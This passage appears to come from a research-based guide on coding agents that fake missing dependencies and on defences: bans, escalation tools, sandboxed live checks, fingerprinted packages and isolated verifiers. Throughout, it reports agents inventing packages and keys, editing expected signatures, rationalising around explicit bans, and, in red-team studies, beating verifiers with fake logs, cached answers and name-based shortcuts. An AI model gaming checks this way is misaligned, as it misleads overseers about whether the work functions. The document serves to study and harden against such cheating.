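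Matter ran the probes with the agent-based installation tools Repo2Run and SetupX. The first runs used GPT-4o, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and had no rule against replacing a package. The agents fabricated the package in almost every run, and both tools reported success. Most agents never opened CONTRIBUTING.md.

To see whether this happened only in small artificial projects, Matter also altered four real ones. In three of them, it removed a component that was still available from a public source, and SetupX restored it correctly each time. In the fourth, a chatbot framework called nonebot2, Matter added a test that checked the signature on an incoming message using a secret key that was nowhere in the project.

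The agent looked for the key and tried to guess it. When that failed, it made up a key, wrote a fake package to supply it, and edited the signature that the test expected. The test passed because the expected signature and the one it was compared with now both came from the invented key. In the invoicing program, an agent could use the same steps to make a test of the payment company's notifications pass without the company's key.

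### A ban with nothing else

The simplest remedy is to forbid stand-ins. Matter wrote a two-sentence rule that forbade the agent from working around a missing dependency "by writing, stubbing, mocking, vendoring, or reimplementing it yourself". (Vendoring means copying a package's code into the project.) If no real source offered the package, the agent had to report that it could not set up the project.

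Matter added the rule to SetupX's prompt and ran it with Qwen3.5-Plus. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it, a drop that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). Of the other nine runs with the rule, five ended in a refusal and four reached the step limit, so the agent did what the rule asked in only about a fifth of these 24 runs.

A rule may be easier to overlook in a long prompt. The agent fabricated the package in 6 of 8 runs with the original prompt, but in 3 of 8 with a prompt a third as long that kept the rule. When Matter padded the short prompt to the original length with neutral text, the agent again fabricated the package in 6 of 8 runs. A difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

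A later comparison gives another reason not to rely on the ban alone. Matter showed the agents CONTRIBUTING.md at the first step and put the ban either in that file or in the prompt. The agents fabricated the package in all 12 runs with the ban in the prompt and in 9 of 12 with it in the file. That difference may also be chance, but the results show that even a ban in the prompt can fail to prevent fabrication.

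### Rules in project files

Firms often put rules for agents in files within the project itself. Many coding agents automatically read AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, but an agent has to decide to open CONTRIBUTING.md.

When Matter put the ban in CONTRIBUTING.md without showing the file to the agents, the agents fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, compared with 24 of 24 when the file contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file. One agent opened it, quoted the rule and refused to write a replacement.

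*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found the same habit in a larger test. Four agents worked on issues from 49 open-source projects that had rules about AI contributions. When the relevant rule was in a file that did not load automatically, the agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs.

Putting rules in an automatically loaded file helped with only some of them. When Yang and colleagues used AGENTS.md to quote a project's ban on all AI contributions, three of the agents still never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. Quoting rules that required certain checks also did little to raise compliance. But when agents had skipped the checks, one message naming the broken rule raised compliance to at least 90% for every agent. Asking for a missing live check after the agent says it has finished is therefore worthwhile.

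*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 49.7% of the projects it studied had rules about verifying work before declaring it done. Hora and Robbes recommend that agent instruction files also include guidance on when to mock.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents follow such files by comparing the files with the changes agents later made to the same projects. For 2,053 instructions, the researchers wrote scripts that checked the changed files for compliance. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The average compliance rate was 59.8% overall and 49.2% for instructions about testing.

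These rates are rough. In a manual review of 94 scripts, only 71% measured the instruction correctly, and half of the instructions applied to three or fewer sets of changes. Voria and colleagues also had to exclude instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as "Run the program against the payment company's test account." To check compliance with that one, a firm would have to look in the command log or the payment company's records.

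### Agents that quote the rule and break it

Some of Matter's agents broke the ban even though they had clearly read it. SetupX resent the prompt containing the ban at every step and saved a short written thought with each command, so the logs show what the agent had considered.

In one run on `feedpin`, the agent considered writing a mock of the vendor's package, remembered the ban, and found that the company's server was unreachable. Three steps later, it mentioned the ban again but reasoned that the package was normally part of the machine's setup, so supplying one was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". It created the fake package in the same step.

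In a run on `sentinelclaim`, the agent quoted the ban, called it "explicit" and concluded that it should report the failure. Later in the same reply, it decided that writing the package was not really stubbing but "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". It then wrote and installed the package.

Both agents accepted the ban, then described their work in a way that made the ban seem not to apply. A stricter tone probably wouldn't have stopped them, since they did not dispute that they had to follow the rule. A rule that specifically mentions this excuse might work better, though Matter did not test one.

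### Combining a ban, an escalation tool and a stop

SetupX and Repo2Run have many features that could affect the results, so Matter built a simpler harness, MinimalSetupAgent. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for finishing with an explanation. A run could last up to 60 steps or 45 minutes. Matter then ran the project's tests on a fresh machine without a network, using the files and packages the agent had left.

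These experiments used `sentinelclaim` and `certpin`, plus a third project, `atlas`, that an agent could set up by following its documentation. Matter first tried changing the goal in the prompt. One version asked the agent to make the tests pass, and the other asked it to report whether they passed. With each version, the agents fabricated the package in all 24 impossible runs. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result when they left out the request to pass the tests.

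Matter then made the two impossible probes more realistic, because one agent had remarked that its project looked like a test setup. The next experiments added the remedies from the earlier studies. One was Gomez's policy file, which mentions "mock or fake data" but not fake packages. In some versions, Matter added an explicit ban on replacing a missing package. Another was a strict prompt, adapted from Zhong and colleagues, which put a similar ban in the agent's main instructions and told the agent to stop and explain what it could not obtain.

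The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, which on these probes means that the agent cheated.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Escalation tool | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file | 16 | 16 |
| Policy file and escalation tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy file with explicit ban | 14 | 3 |
| Policy file with explicit ban, and escalation tool | 2 | 0 |
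| Strict prompt with explicit ban | 3 | 0 |
| Strict prompt with explicit ban, escalation tool and stop | 0 | 0 |

The escalation tool had no effect on its own, and neither model used it. For Qwen, the explicit ban in the policy file also made little difference by itself, but combining it with the tool cut the count from 14 to 2. An agent therefore seems to need both a clear ban on writing the package and something else it can do. The general policy against cheating was not clear enough for Qwen, even with the tool.

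The tool matters even when an agent obeys the ban. With the strict prompt, Qwen cheated in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. Luna stopped and reported the failure every time. In the last version, the harness ended the run as soon as it accepted an escalation report. Qwen then reported the failure in 15 runs and reached the limit in one.

Matter added the stop because some agents had escalated and then kept working, so they could still write the package anyway. The stop's own effect is unknown because no version combined the strict prompt and the tool without the stop. The last three versions also can't be ranked for Qwen, because the differences between 3, 2 and 0 cheating runs out of 16 could easily be chance.

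None of the remedies made the agents refuse work they could do. They set up `atlas` in all eight runs of every version and never escalated on it. But `atlas` came with a documented script, so it was a fairly easy test of whether an agent gives up too soon.

Even the result of 0 out of 16 leaves a good deal of doubt. If the true rate of cheating were 17%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 16 runs. The experiments also covered only two models and two missing Python packages. A missing key or an unreachable test account might lead an agent to cheat in other ways.

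### The same words in other harnesses

Matter then applied the best-performing combination to Repo2Run and SetupX, again with Qwen3.5-Plus. These harnesses originally read the agent's actions from its text. Repo2Run picks shell commands out of the reply, and SetupX expects a structured format called JSON. MinimalSetupAgent instead used native tool calls, in which the model requests a tool through a dedicated channel. Matter tried the combination both with text-based actions and with native tool calls, doing 16 runs on the impossible probes each time.

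| Version | Repo2Run: cheated | Repo2Run: escalated | SetupX: cheated | SetupX: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Remedy added, actions as text | 16 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Remedy added, native tool calls | 13 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Remedy, native tool calls and new prompt | 0 | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |

The remedy was worded the same way throughout, but in Repo2Run it had no effect when escalation was just another text action. Even with native tool calls, the agent cheated in 13 runs, and in one of those it also escalated. Repo2Run's prompt strongly urges the agent to get the tests to pass, and the harness repeats this after every step. The agent stopped cheating only when Matter replaced that prompt with MinimalSetupAgent's and removed the reminder.

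Matter made those two changes together, and the new prompt was also shorter, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the difference. The earlier experiment with the reworded goal suggests that a milder goal would not have been enough without the ban and the tool. A firm that bans stand-ins should still search the rest of its instructions for phrases such as "make all the tests pass". Anthropic's *claude 4 best practices* also warns that models can focus too heavily on passing tests.

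### What an escalation should contain

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) tested escalation on a wider range of obstacles. It used 102 bug-fixing tasks with added faults, such as a read-only disk, a missing package or a connection that failed twice and then recovered. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an escalation tool. Even without the tool, an agent could finish honestly by marking its work as unverified.

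For obstacles that only outside help could remove, the tool cut the share of runs that used up all 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led to more acceptable endings for five of the six obstacles of this kind. The exception was a missing package. Without the tool, 43.9% of those runs ended acceptably, with the agent marking its work as unverified. With the tool, 39.8% ended with either that or an escalation, and the difference could be chance. The tool may not have helped here because an agent can write a replacement for a missing package, but not for a disk it has no permission to change. The score covers only how each run ended, so it doesn't show whether agents wrote replacements.

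An agent that has a tool for giving up can also use it too early. In ten runs, agents escalated a connection failure before changing any code, though the connection would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten runs were from GPT-5.6 Terra.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate whether a person could act on each of 3,149 escalation reports, and it rated 74.1% as sufficient. Nearly all of the reports named the obstacle, the help the agent needed and the condition for resuming work. The most common gap, found in 35.7% of the reports, was that the agent did not fully explain what it had finished and what it had or hadn't checked. The invoicing firm, for example, could learn that the payment package is missing but not that the refund code is untested.

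### An instruction for the invoicing program

The table gives an instruction the firm could use, with the evidence for each clause. The clauses come from different experiments, and nobody has tested them together. `report_blocked` stands for an escalation tool the firm would have to add to the harness.

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The task is complete only when the payment company's test account shows the right charge. Passing other tests is not enough. | In Repo2Run, cheating stopped only after Matter replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests. A reworded goal had no effect by itself. |
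| If the package or the connection fails, try the documented ways to get it. Try a failed connection at least three times. | Chen and colleagues found ten runs in which agents gave up on a fault that cleared after two failed calls. |
| If it is still unavailable, do not write, stub, mock, copy or reimplement it to make a check pass. | With an escalation tool and a policy file, adding an explicit ban cut cheating from 16 runs to 2 for Qwen and from 5 to 0 for Luna. |
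| This applies even if the replacement seems to be part of setting up the environment. | Two of Matter's agents used this excuse after mentioning the ban. Nobody has tested a clause against it. |
| You may use test doubles to test how the program handles errors. List each one in your report. | Ning and colleagues described a mock that caught a repeated payment request, which a check on the result had missed. |
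| Finish and save the work that does not need the payment company. Then call `report_blocked` and stop. Reporting a blocked task is an acceptable result. | With a ban but no escalation tool, Qwen worked until the step limit in 13 of 16 runs. With the tool and a stop, it reported the failure in 15. |
| In the report, give the error, the work you finished, the checks you did not run, the help you need and how to tell when work can resume. | In 35.7% of the reports that Chen and colleagues rated, the account of the agent's progress was incomplete. |

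The clause about finishing other work is a compromise. Matter's agents had only one job, so stopping at once left no other work undone. Most of the invoicing program doesn't depend on the payment company, so asking the agent to escalate last lets it finish that part first, but also gives it more time to write a fake package.

The firm should keep the instruction short and put it in the agent's main prompt or in a file that the harness always loads. `report_blocked` should be a native tool, and the harness should end the run when the agent calls it. Technical barriers can then cover cases where the agent ignores the instruction.

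Before relying on the instruction, the firm can test it on a task the agent cannot complete. It removes the payment package and the test key from a copy of the project, blocks the places where the agent could get them, and runs the agent 16 times. Any successful charge in the test results must then be false. The firm should also run the agent 16 times with everything available. If the agent escalates in those runs, the instruction is making it give up on work it could do.

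## Building environments where checks must reach the real interface

An agent can ignore an instruction not to fake a component, so a firm can also set up the agent's environment (the machines, files, accounts and network connections it works with) to make checks against a fake fail.

After the agent has finished the invoicing program, a verifier does the final check. It creates an invoice for a random amount, runs the program on a clean machine, and looks up the charge in the payment company's test records. Seven design steps make this check work. Each blocks a way of passing without a working program, but each also has a drawback.

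### 1. Put the real service inside the environment

The firm gives the agent a test account at the payment company and a local copy of the real database. The agent then has no reason to invent either one, and if it still uses a mock, the reason can't be that the service was unreachable.

According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, an account can have up to five sandboxes, each with its own settings and data. A firm can give one to the agent and keep another for the final check. Some accounts also have an older test mode that shares settings with the live account. A change there may affect live payments, so the agent should get a sandbox instead.

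The firm has to create test customers and open the agent's network to the payment company's address. One test can also change the state of a test card that a later test uses, so Stripe recommends a different card for each independent scenario. Even then, sandbox tests don't cover processing by card networks or, by default, emails to customers.

### 2. Make the live check as easy to run as the unit tests

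If the unit tests take one command and two seconds, while a live check requires starting a database, finding a key and creating a customer, the agent will probably run only the unit tests. The firm can put the whole live check into one script, `check-live`, which charges a test invoice and prints the amount owed next to the amount in the payment company's records.

Agents often make several edits between checks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested seven coding models and found that a recognizable check followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing steps before the next edit or the end of the run. Checking this rarely gives an agent few chances to notice an error, though it isn't necessarily careless, since one change can take several edits.

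Reminders alone don't ensure a good check. On one benchmark, agents that were reminded after an edit ran a command within two steps 90% to 97% of the time. Some of these checks didn't test everything the task required. One agent, asked to speed up a database query, confirmed that the answer was unchanged but overlooked the time limit. With a ready-made script, the firm decides what the check covers.

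The firm has to maintain the script. The agent can also read it, so a program could pass on the script's invoices and fail on others. The final check therefore needs different invoices.

### 3. Install dependencies from fixed sources and compare fingerprints

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. The firm keeps a list of approved packages with their versions and fingerprints. For the final check, the clean machine downloads each package from its official source and rejects any file whose fingerprint differs from the one on the list. Python's installer, pip, has a `--require-hashes` option for this.

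Checking only a package's name is much weaker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. When the researchers told agents to look for shortcuts, the agents built packages with the required names but no working contents, and the system listed them as installed. A fake package under the payment company's name would have the wrong fingerprint, so the installation would fail.

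The list must be somewhere the agent can't edit, or the agent could add the fake package's fingerprint. Fingerprints also don't protect against the agent replacing a program after installation. In the display task, another shortcut was to replace the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected sizes. The final check should therefore use packages installed by the clean machine, not the agent's copies.

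The main drawback is slower updates. If the agent has a good reason to use a new library, someone has to approve it and add it to the list.

### 4. Use values the agent cannot predict, and read them back separately

After the agent has finished, the verifier picks an amount between $10.00 and $999.99, so a program that always charges the same amount has at most a 1 in 99,000 chance of matching it. The verifier also creates a random invoice number, which the program must attach so that the verifier can find the charge.

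The verifier then reads the charge with its own code and key. If it used a lookup function written by the agent, an error in that function could hide an error in the charge. For example, the charging function might send 50 for a 50-dollar invoice, and the lookup function might report the resulting 50 cents as 50 dollars.

Each charge needs a new amount so that an agent can't pass by reusing an earlier result. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to write a faster program for averaging numbers on a graphics processor. An attacking agent returned correct answers during the accuracy test and zeros during the timed runs. When the verifier began checking the timed answers too, the attacker calculated the answer once and returned the stored copy each time, which worked because every timed run used the same input. Using new input for every run stopped this.

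Random values make failures harder to reproduce, so the verifier has to log the values it uses. They can also miss unusual cases. If a rounding fault affects 10% of amounts, a test with one random invoice will miss it 90% of the time, and a test with 20 will miss it about 12% of the time, so the firm should keep the 19.99-dollar and yen invoices as fixed cases.

### 5. Judge by the real component's own records

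Since the firm's database can show a payment that never happened, the verifier retrieves a list of every charge since the test began from the payment company. Exactly one charge should have the random invoice number, and it should have succeeded for the right amount in the right currency. The verifier then checks that the firm's database agrees.

The type of lookup matters because a new Stripe charge may not appear in search results immediately. If the verifier searches, finds nothing and repeats the charge request, it may create a second charge. Stripe recommends retrieving the new object by its ID or using a list. A list also shows whether the program charged the customer twice.

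A log is much weaker evidence if the agent's program writes it. Another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks was to repair a program that should shut down its worker programs in an orderly way. An attacking agent printed the log lines that a proper shutdown would produce and received full marks. The revised verifier checked whether the workers actually stopped, so the attacker replaced them with its own workers, which behaved as expected. The final fix prevented the submitted program from changing the original workers.

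An agent with a key can also create misleading records at the payment company, so the final check should use a sandbox whose key the agent has never had.

The firm has to write a lookup for each component, and some components keep no useful record. For email, the verifier can look in the firm's own test mailbox.

### 6. Rerun the check in a fresh environment after the last edit

A program may pass a live check and still fail later, either because the agent broke it while tidying the code or because it depends on something that exists only on the agent's machine. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a program to draw an image. The submission relied on another program in the agent's workspace, so it drew the image correctly there but failed in the grading environment, where the other program was missing.

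*SemaPLC* (2026), a harness for agents that program industrial controllers, invalidates every earlier check result whenever the code changes, so the agent doesn't decide which checks an edit might have affected. Before delivery, the harness confirms that the file's fingerprint matches the one in the last successful build.

The invoicing firm can do the same. When the agent submits its work, the harness records the project's fingerprint, copies the project to a clean machine, installs the approved packages and creates an empty database. The verifier then runs the random invoices. Any later edit changes the fingerprint and invalidates the result.

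Working on a copy also protects the submission from the tests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a harness prompted an agent to recheck a website it had set up. The agent published test content to the site, left it there and failed the task.

This step requires a full installation each time, which may take several minutes. The firm can run it only on submissions and let the agent use `check-live` while it works.

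### 7. Keep the verifier outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the verifier can delete a failing test. Hiding the test script, as DeployBench did, helps only if the agent can't change the programs that run it. An agent could replace Python with a program that always reports success, or leave a background process that waits for the test script to appear and overwrites it.

The firm should therefore use two machines that the agent has never touched. One runs the invoicing program under a restricted user account, with a key that can create test charges. The other runs the verifier, with a key that can only read them. The harness copies the program's source files and database layout, but not the agent's tests, installed packages or running processes.

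Besides a second machine, this approach requires deciding exactly which files to copy. If the harness copies too many, it may include a tampered tool, and if it copies too few, a correct program will fail.

### How well hardening works

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough for them to resist stronger models. They first moved each verifier to a separate machine. They decided which files to copy there by running a known solution and recording what it changed.

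For most tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna then acted as both attacker and fixer. As the attacker, it could read the verifier's code and had three attempts per round to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeded, the fixer changed the verifier, the task's setup or the list of files to copy. The system kept a change only if it passed three tests:

- A reviewing model agreed that the change had not weakened the checks or altered the task.
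- Saved correct solutions still passed.
- A new agent could still solve the task without seeing the verifier.

The process ran for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then tried to cheat on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model and type of attempt | Original | Verifier moved | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, cheating without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
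| Claude Opus 5, cheating with the code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating without the code | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating with the code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, honest work | 90.5% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating without the code | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating with the code | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |
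| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest work | 80.7% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

Moving the verifier worked well against published tricks, such as replacing Python. When the researchers described eight of these tricks to Opus 5, its attacks succeeded 95.4% of the time against the original verifiers and 18.3% of the time after the move. But the move made little difference when the attacker could read the verifier's code, so a firm that has moved its verifier should also keep the code secret.

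Even after all the repairs, Opus 5 with access to the code beat 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Results varied between benchmarks. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 35.1% of attempts without the code, down from 90.1%. On KernelBench, which rewards fast programs for graphics processors, its cheating rate fell to zero without the code but was 81.1% with it.

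The averaging task shows why a failed attack is limited evidence of safety. The process labelled the task's verifier "robust" after three attacks in a row failed. Opus 5 later beat it by doing the calculation on the CPU, while the verifier timed only the GPU.

These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the stronger models were told to cheat and the researchers chose Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on. The results are better evidence about the defences, and show that separation and repeated repairs helped against models stronger than the one making the repairs.

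### What a disk monitor reveals about simulated parts

In a separate audit, Zeng and colleagues told three models, which couldn't see the verifiers' code, to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found successful cheats in 409 environments, or 22%.

One task called for a script that monitors disks using SMART data, which are the disks' own diagnostic readings. An agent's script ignored the readings and printed ready-made reports based on disk names such as `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`, and the verifier accepted them. The script would be useless on an ordinary computer, where disks have names like `sda` that don't indicate their condition.

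The disks were evidently simulated, and whoever prepared them had put the answers in their names. Any simulated part can have this problem, because its maker has to decide how it should behave and may leave signs of that decision. An agent can then pass by reading those signs, even if the rest of the environment is real. Moving the verifier to another machine would not have helped here, because the script needed only the names.

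Neutral names would have blocked this shortcut. A stronger test is to swap the data so that the disk called `healthy_ssd` has the readings of a failing one. A script that relies on the name will still report that disk as healthy, while one that reads the data will change its report.

The invoicing environment could have the same weakness. If the test customers are called "Good Card" and "Declined Card", a program could predict whether each payment will succeed from the customer's name. The firm should give customers random names and swap their cards between runs.

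The firm also can't remove every sign that a program is running in a sandbox. Secret test keys start with `sk_test_`, according to Stripe's *API keys*. The program can read its key, so it could behave differently in test mode, perhaps because of a setting the agent added for convenience and forgot. A reviewer can search the code for `test_`, but the supervised live charge is still necessary because it runs the program with a live key.

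### Whether a completion guard helps

A completion guard is a rule or program that intervenes when an agent tries to finish. Wang and colleagues studied methods that automatically revise an agent's harness over many rounds. One method made two changes relevant to self-verification in MiniSWE, a coding harness running GPT-5.4.

The first was a set of written instructions that prohibited the agent from accepting proxy checks or fabricated substitutes as evidence that it had finished. The instructions also required the agent to rerun a successful check after any later edit, because the edit made the earlier check invalid.

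The second was a program that ran when the agent submitted its work and looked for problems such as missing files, tests the agent had never opened or failures it had not resolved. If the program found one, it paused the submission and showed a warning. It gave each warning only once, so an agent could proceed by submitting the same work again.

The researchers added each change separately to the original agent and ran all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 eight times.

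| Agent | Average tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% |
| With a general reminder to run tests | 65.9% |
| With the written instructions | 67.7% |
| With the guard program | 69.1% |
| Complete revised agent | 70.2% |

The guard program probably helped a little, but the evidence is weak. The original agent's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so its average is uncertain by nearly 2 points. The 1.8-point gain from the instructions could easily be chance. The guard's 3.2-point gain is more promising, though the method developed the guard on many of the same tasks. On a different coding benchmark, the complete revised agent scored slightly lower than the original, 21.1% against 23.5%.

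Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of prompting or checking agents. Harnesses that made agents recheck their own work by rejecting their first attempt to finish raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points, at 1.60 to 1.76 times the original cost. Having a separate model test the work and return its findings raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. Neither study measured whether agents used fewer stand-ins for the real system.

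### Cost and unstable services

Running all seven steps after every edit would take too long. Stripe's *Automated testing* also advises against constant live requests, because Stripe limits their number. It recommends simulated responses for routine tests, with occasional requests to a test environment to see whether the real responses have changed. The invoicing agent can use test doubles after most edits, run `check-live` after changing the payment code, and run all seven steps when it submits its work.

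Repairing a verifier can be fairly cheap. Zeng and colleagues estimate that model use costs $1.45 per task for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for KernelBench. These figures leave out some model calls and the time a firm would spend building the environment.

If each live check has a 2% chance of failing because an outside service is down, a run with 50 checks has a 64% chance of at least one such false alarm.

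The harness can reduce this problem by recording a lost connection or an outage as "inconclusive" instead of "failed". It should look for a completed charge before retrying, in case only the reply was lost. An inconclusive check still doesn't count as a pass. *SemaPLC* follows that rule, which means finished work may have to wait until the service recovers.

### Secrets

An agent with a payment key could leak it or use it for another purpose. The firm should provide a restricted key, which allows only the operations the firm selects. Stripe points out that these limits also apply to anyone else who obtains the key. Stripe's restricted test keys start with `rk_test_`, so the firm can program the harness not to start if it finds any other kind of key.

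The final check runs the agent's program with a second key that the agent has never seen, and the program could print that key or send it elsewhere. The firm can limit this risk by letting the clean machine connect only to the payment company and by replacing the key after the run. Stripe also recommends reviewing request logs for misused keys.

### Tasks made unfairly hard

A stricter verifier can reject correct work. When Zeng and colleagues left out the three tests for proposed repairs, Opus 5's success rate on honest work fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% with them. Even with the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

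In one case, an agent had to write a command-line program that classified images. A proposed repair shortened the list of files that the harness copied to the verifier, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. A new agent then wrote a correct program that failed because it used a file missing from the list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept the new protection against cheating.

Real interfaces can also be difficult in ways unrelated to the task. In Liang and Ho's benchmark, an agent testing a checkout page accidentally moved the browser's focus away from the payment form and could no longer type in it. Refreshing the page would have fixed this, but the agent gave up and failed. If the firm only wants to know whether the invoicing program charges correctly, it can give the agent a direct connection to the payment company and test the web page separately.

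The request should state every requirement that the verifier will check. If a charge must include the invoice number, for example, the agent needs to know that before it starts.

The firm should also test the verifier before using it to judge an agent. It can write two correct invoicing programs that work differently, perhaps one that stores amounts in cents and one that stores them as decimals, and confirm that both pass. It then needs several faulty programs, including one that sends dollars instead of cents, one that charges the customer twice and one that uses a fake payment service. If any faulty program passes, the firm has to fix the verifier.

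## Building a simulation and testing it against the real system

The payment company's test account lets an agent check a charge without moving money, but many systems have no equivalent. A hospital can't hand over its patient records for experiments, a chemical plant can't try out a faulty control program, and a robot that drops a part may break it or hurt someone. Even for payments, a firm's bank may offer no test account. In these cases the agent has to do most of its checking in a simulation, and someone has to find out where the simulation is wrong.

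Building a simulation and testing it against the real system requires evidence about that system from outside the agent's memory. For software, the main sources are recorded traffic, a fake written by the service's owner, regular comparisons with the real service, and a model learned from logs.

### Recording and replaying traffic

To make a recording, the firm puts a proxy between the invoicing program and the payment service, runs a range of payments, and saves each request with its reply. It then removes keys, names and card numbers from the saved copies. In later tests, a small local server looks for a recorded request that matches the new one and returns the saved reply.

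The replies come from the payment company, so the agent's beliefs about the interface can't affect them. If the program sent 12.50 during the recording, the saved reply is an error message.

When matching requests, the server has to ignore the invoice number, because every invoice has a new one and nothing would match otherwise. But if it also ignores the amount, a program that sends 50 instead of 5000 cents for a 50-dollar invoice will still get the successful reply recorded for the correct amount. A request with no match should therefore cause an error, not return the nearest reply.

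Simple replay also doesn't keep track of earlier requests. If the recording contains one successful refund, the program can refund the same charge ten times and succeed each time. Making the recording requires running the real service at least once, which is often difficult. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

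### Fakes that the owner maintains

The owner of a service can publish a fake version of it for customers to test with. Ideally, the owner builds the fake from the same code that checks requests in the live service, runs one set of tests against both, and releases a new version of the fake whenever the service changes. Each customer then installs the release that matches the version of the service it uses.

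A service's owner knows rules that no outsider would guess, and if it publishes one good fake, its customers don't each have to write a worse one. An official fake is still simplified, usually in its speed, storage and connections to other companies, and it can lag behind the live service if the owner treats it as a side project. Where no official fake exists, the firm using the agents can make one team responsible for a shared fake, so that each agent doesn't invent its own.

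### Contract tests on a schedule

A contract test sends the same requests to the stand-in and the real component and compares the answers. For the payment service, it might work like this:

1. List the kinds of request the invoicing program makes, taken from its logs. Add requests that the company should refuse, such as an amount of 12.50 or a second refund of the same charge.
2. Send each request to the simulator and to the company's test account, starting both from the same state.
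3. Remove values that should differ, such as times and randomly generated IDs.
4. Compare what remains, including the error codes and any change to the stored records.
5. When the answers differ, correct the simulator, then rerun the program's own tests.

The schedule matters because the company can change its interface even when the firm has changed nothing. If the tests run every Sunday and the company changes its interface on a Monday, the firm can get false passes for six days. Running the tests nightly would cut that to one day.

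Contract tests cover only the requests on the list and detect only the differences that the comparison checks for. They can't cover actions that nobody is allowed to perform on the real system, such as overheating a reactor. Patient data in the real system's responses creates a further difficulty for hospitals. A hospital could run the comparison on its own machines and release only the names and types of the fields that differ, which would be enough to correct many faults in the simulator.

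### Emulators learned from logs

If the firm has a large log of the service's past traffic, software can learn from it to imitate the service. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also keeps track of earlier requests.

Their software first sorts the messages into types, such as "delete, not found" and "delete, succeeded". A person then specifies which field identifies a record, such as a name in a staff directory. The software splits the log into one history per record and combines the histories into a map of which message types can follow which. When a test sends a request, the emulator finds the record's current position on the map and picks the type of reply that followed in the log. It fills in the reply with values from the request where the two should match, and copies the rest from a randomly chosen recorded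 reply of the same type.

If a test tries to delete Judith's entry, the emulator can reply "not found" if nobody has added her yet and "succeeded" if somebody has. But a search for Craig may return his name with somebody else's phone number.

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on parts of each log that they had held back from the learning stage.

| Emulator's reply | Staff directory | Bank |
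|---|---|---|
| Identical to the real reply | 87.98% | 43.67% |
| Right type and right record, but some other values wrong | About 9% | 30.28% |
| Wrong type of reply | 2.92% | 26.05% |

The bank is harder to imitate because its responses depend on arithmetic. A withdrawal succeeds or fails depending on the balance and the amount, and the emulator tracks neither, so it could approve a withdrawal that the bank would refuse. About 26% of the emulator's replies were the wrong type. If the errors were independent, a test that makes three requests would get the right type every time in only about 40% of runs. For Twitter, no replies were identical to the originals, partly because the originals contained changing values such as times and numbers of likes.

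The best older method in the comparison gave identical replies for 33% of the directory requests and 40% of the bank requests, so the new method is a clear improvement for the directory and a small one for the bank. The new method still can't reproduce anything missing from the log. A log of ordinary days contains few outages, and possibly none of the requests that a new program will make.

An emulator like this is useful for checking that a program can read each type of reply, or for load-testing it, but it is a poor basis for a claim about money.

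| Method | Source of the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saved replies from the real service | Has no answer for a new request and no memory of earlier ones |
| Owner's fake | The people who know the rules | Takes shortcuts and may lag behind the live service |
| Contract test | A fresh comparison with the real service | Covers only the listed requests |
| Learned emulator | Patterns in old traffic | Gets calculated values and rare cases wrong |

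These methods work best together. Recordings help the firm build the simulator, and contract tests show when it has stopped being accurate.

### Five office services compared with real accounts

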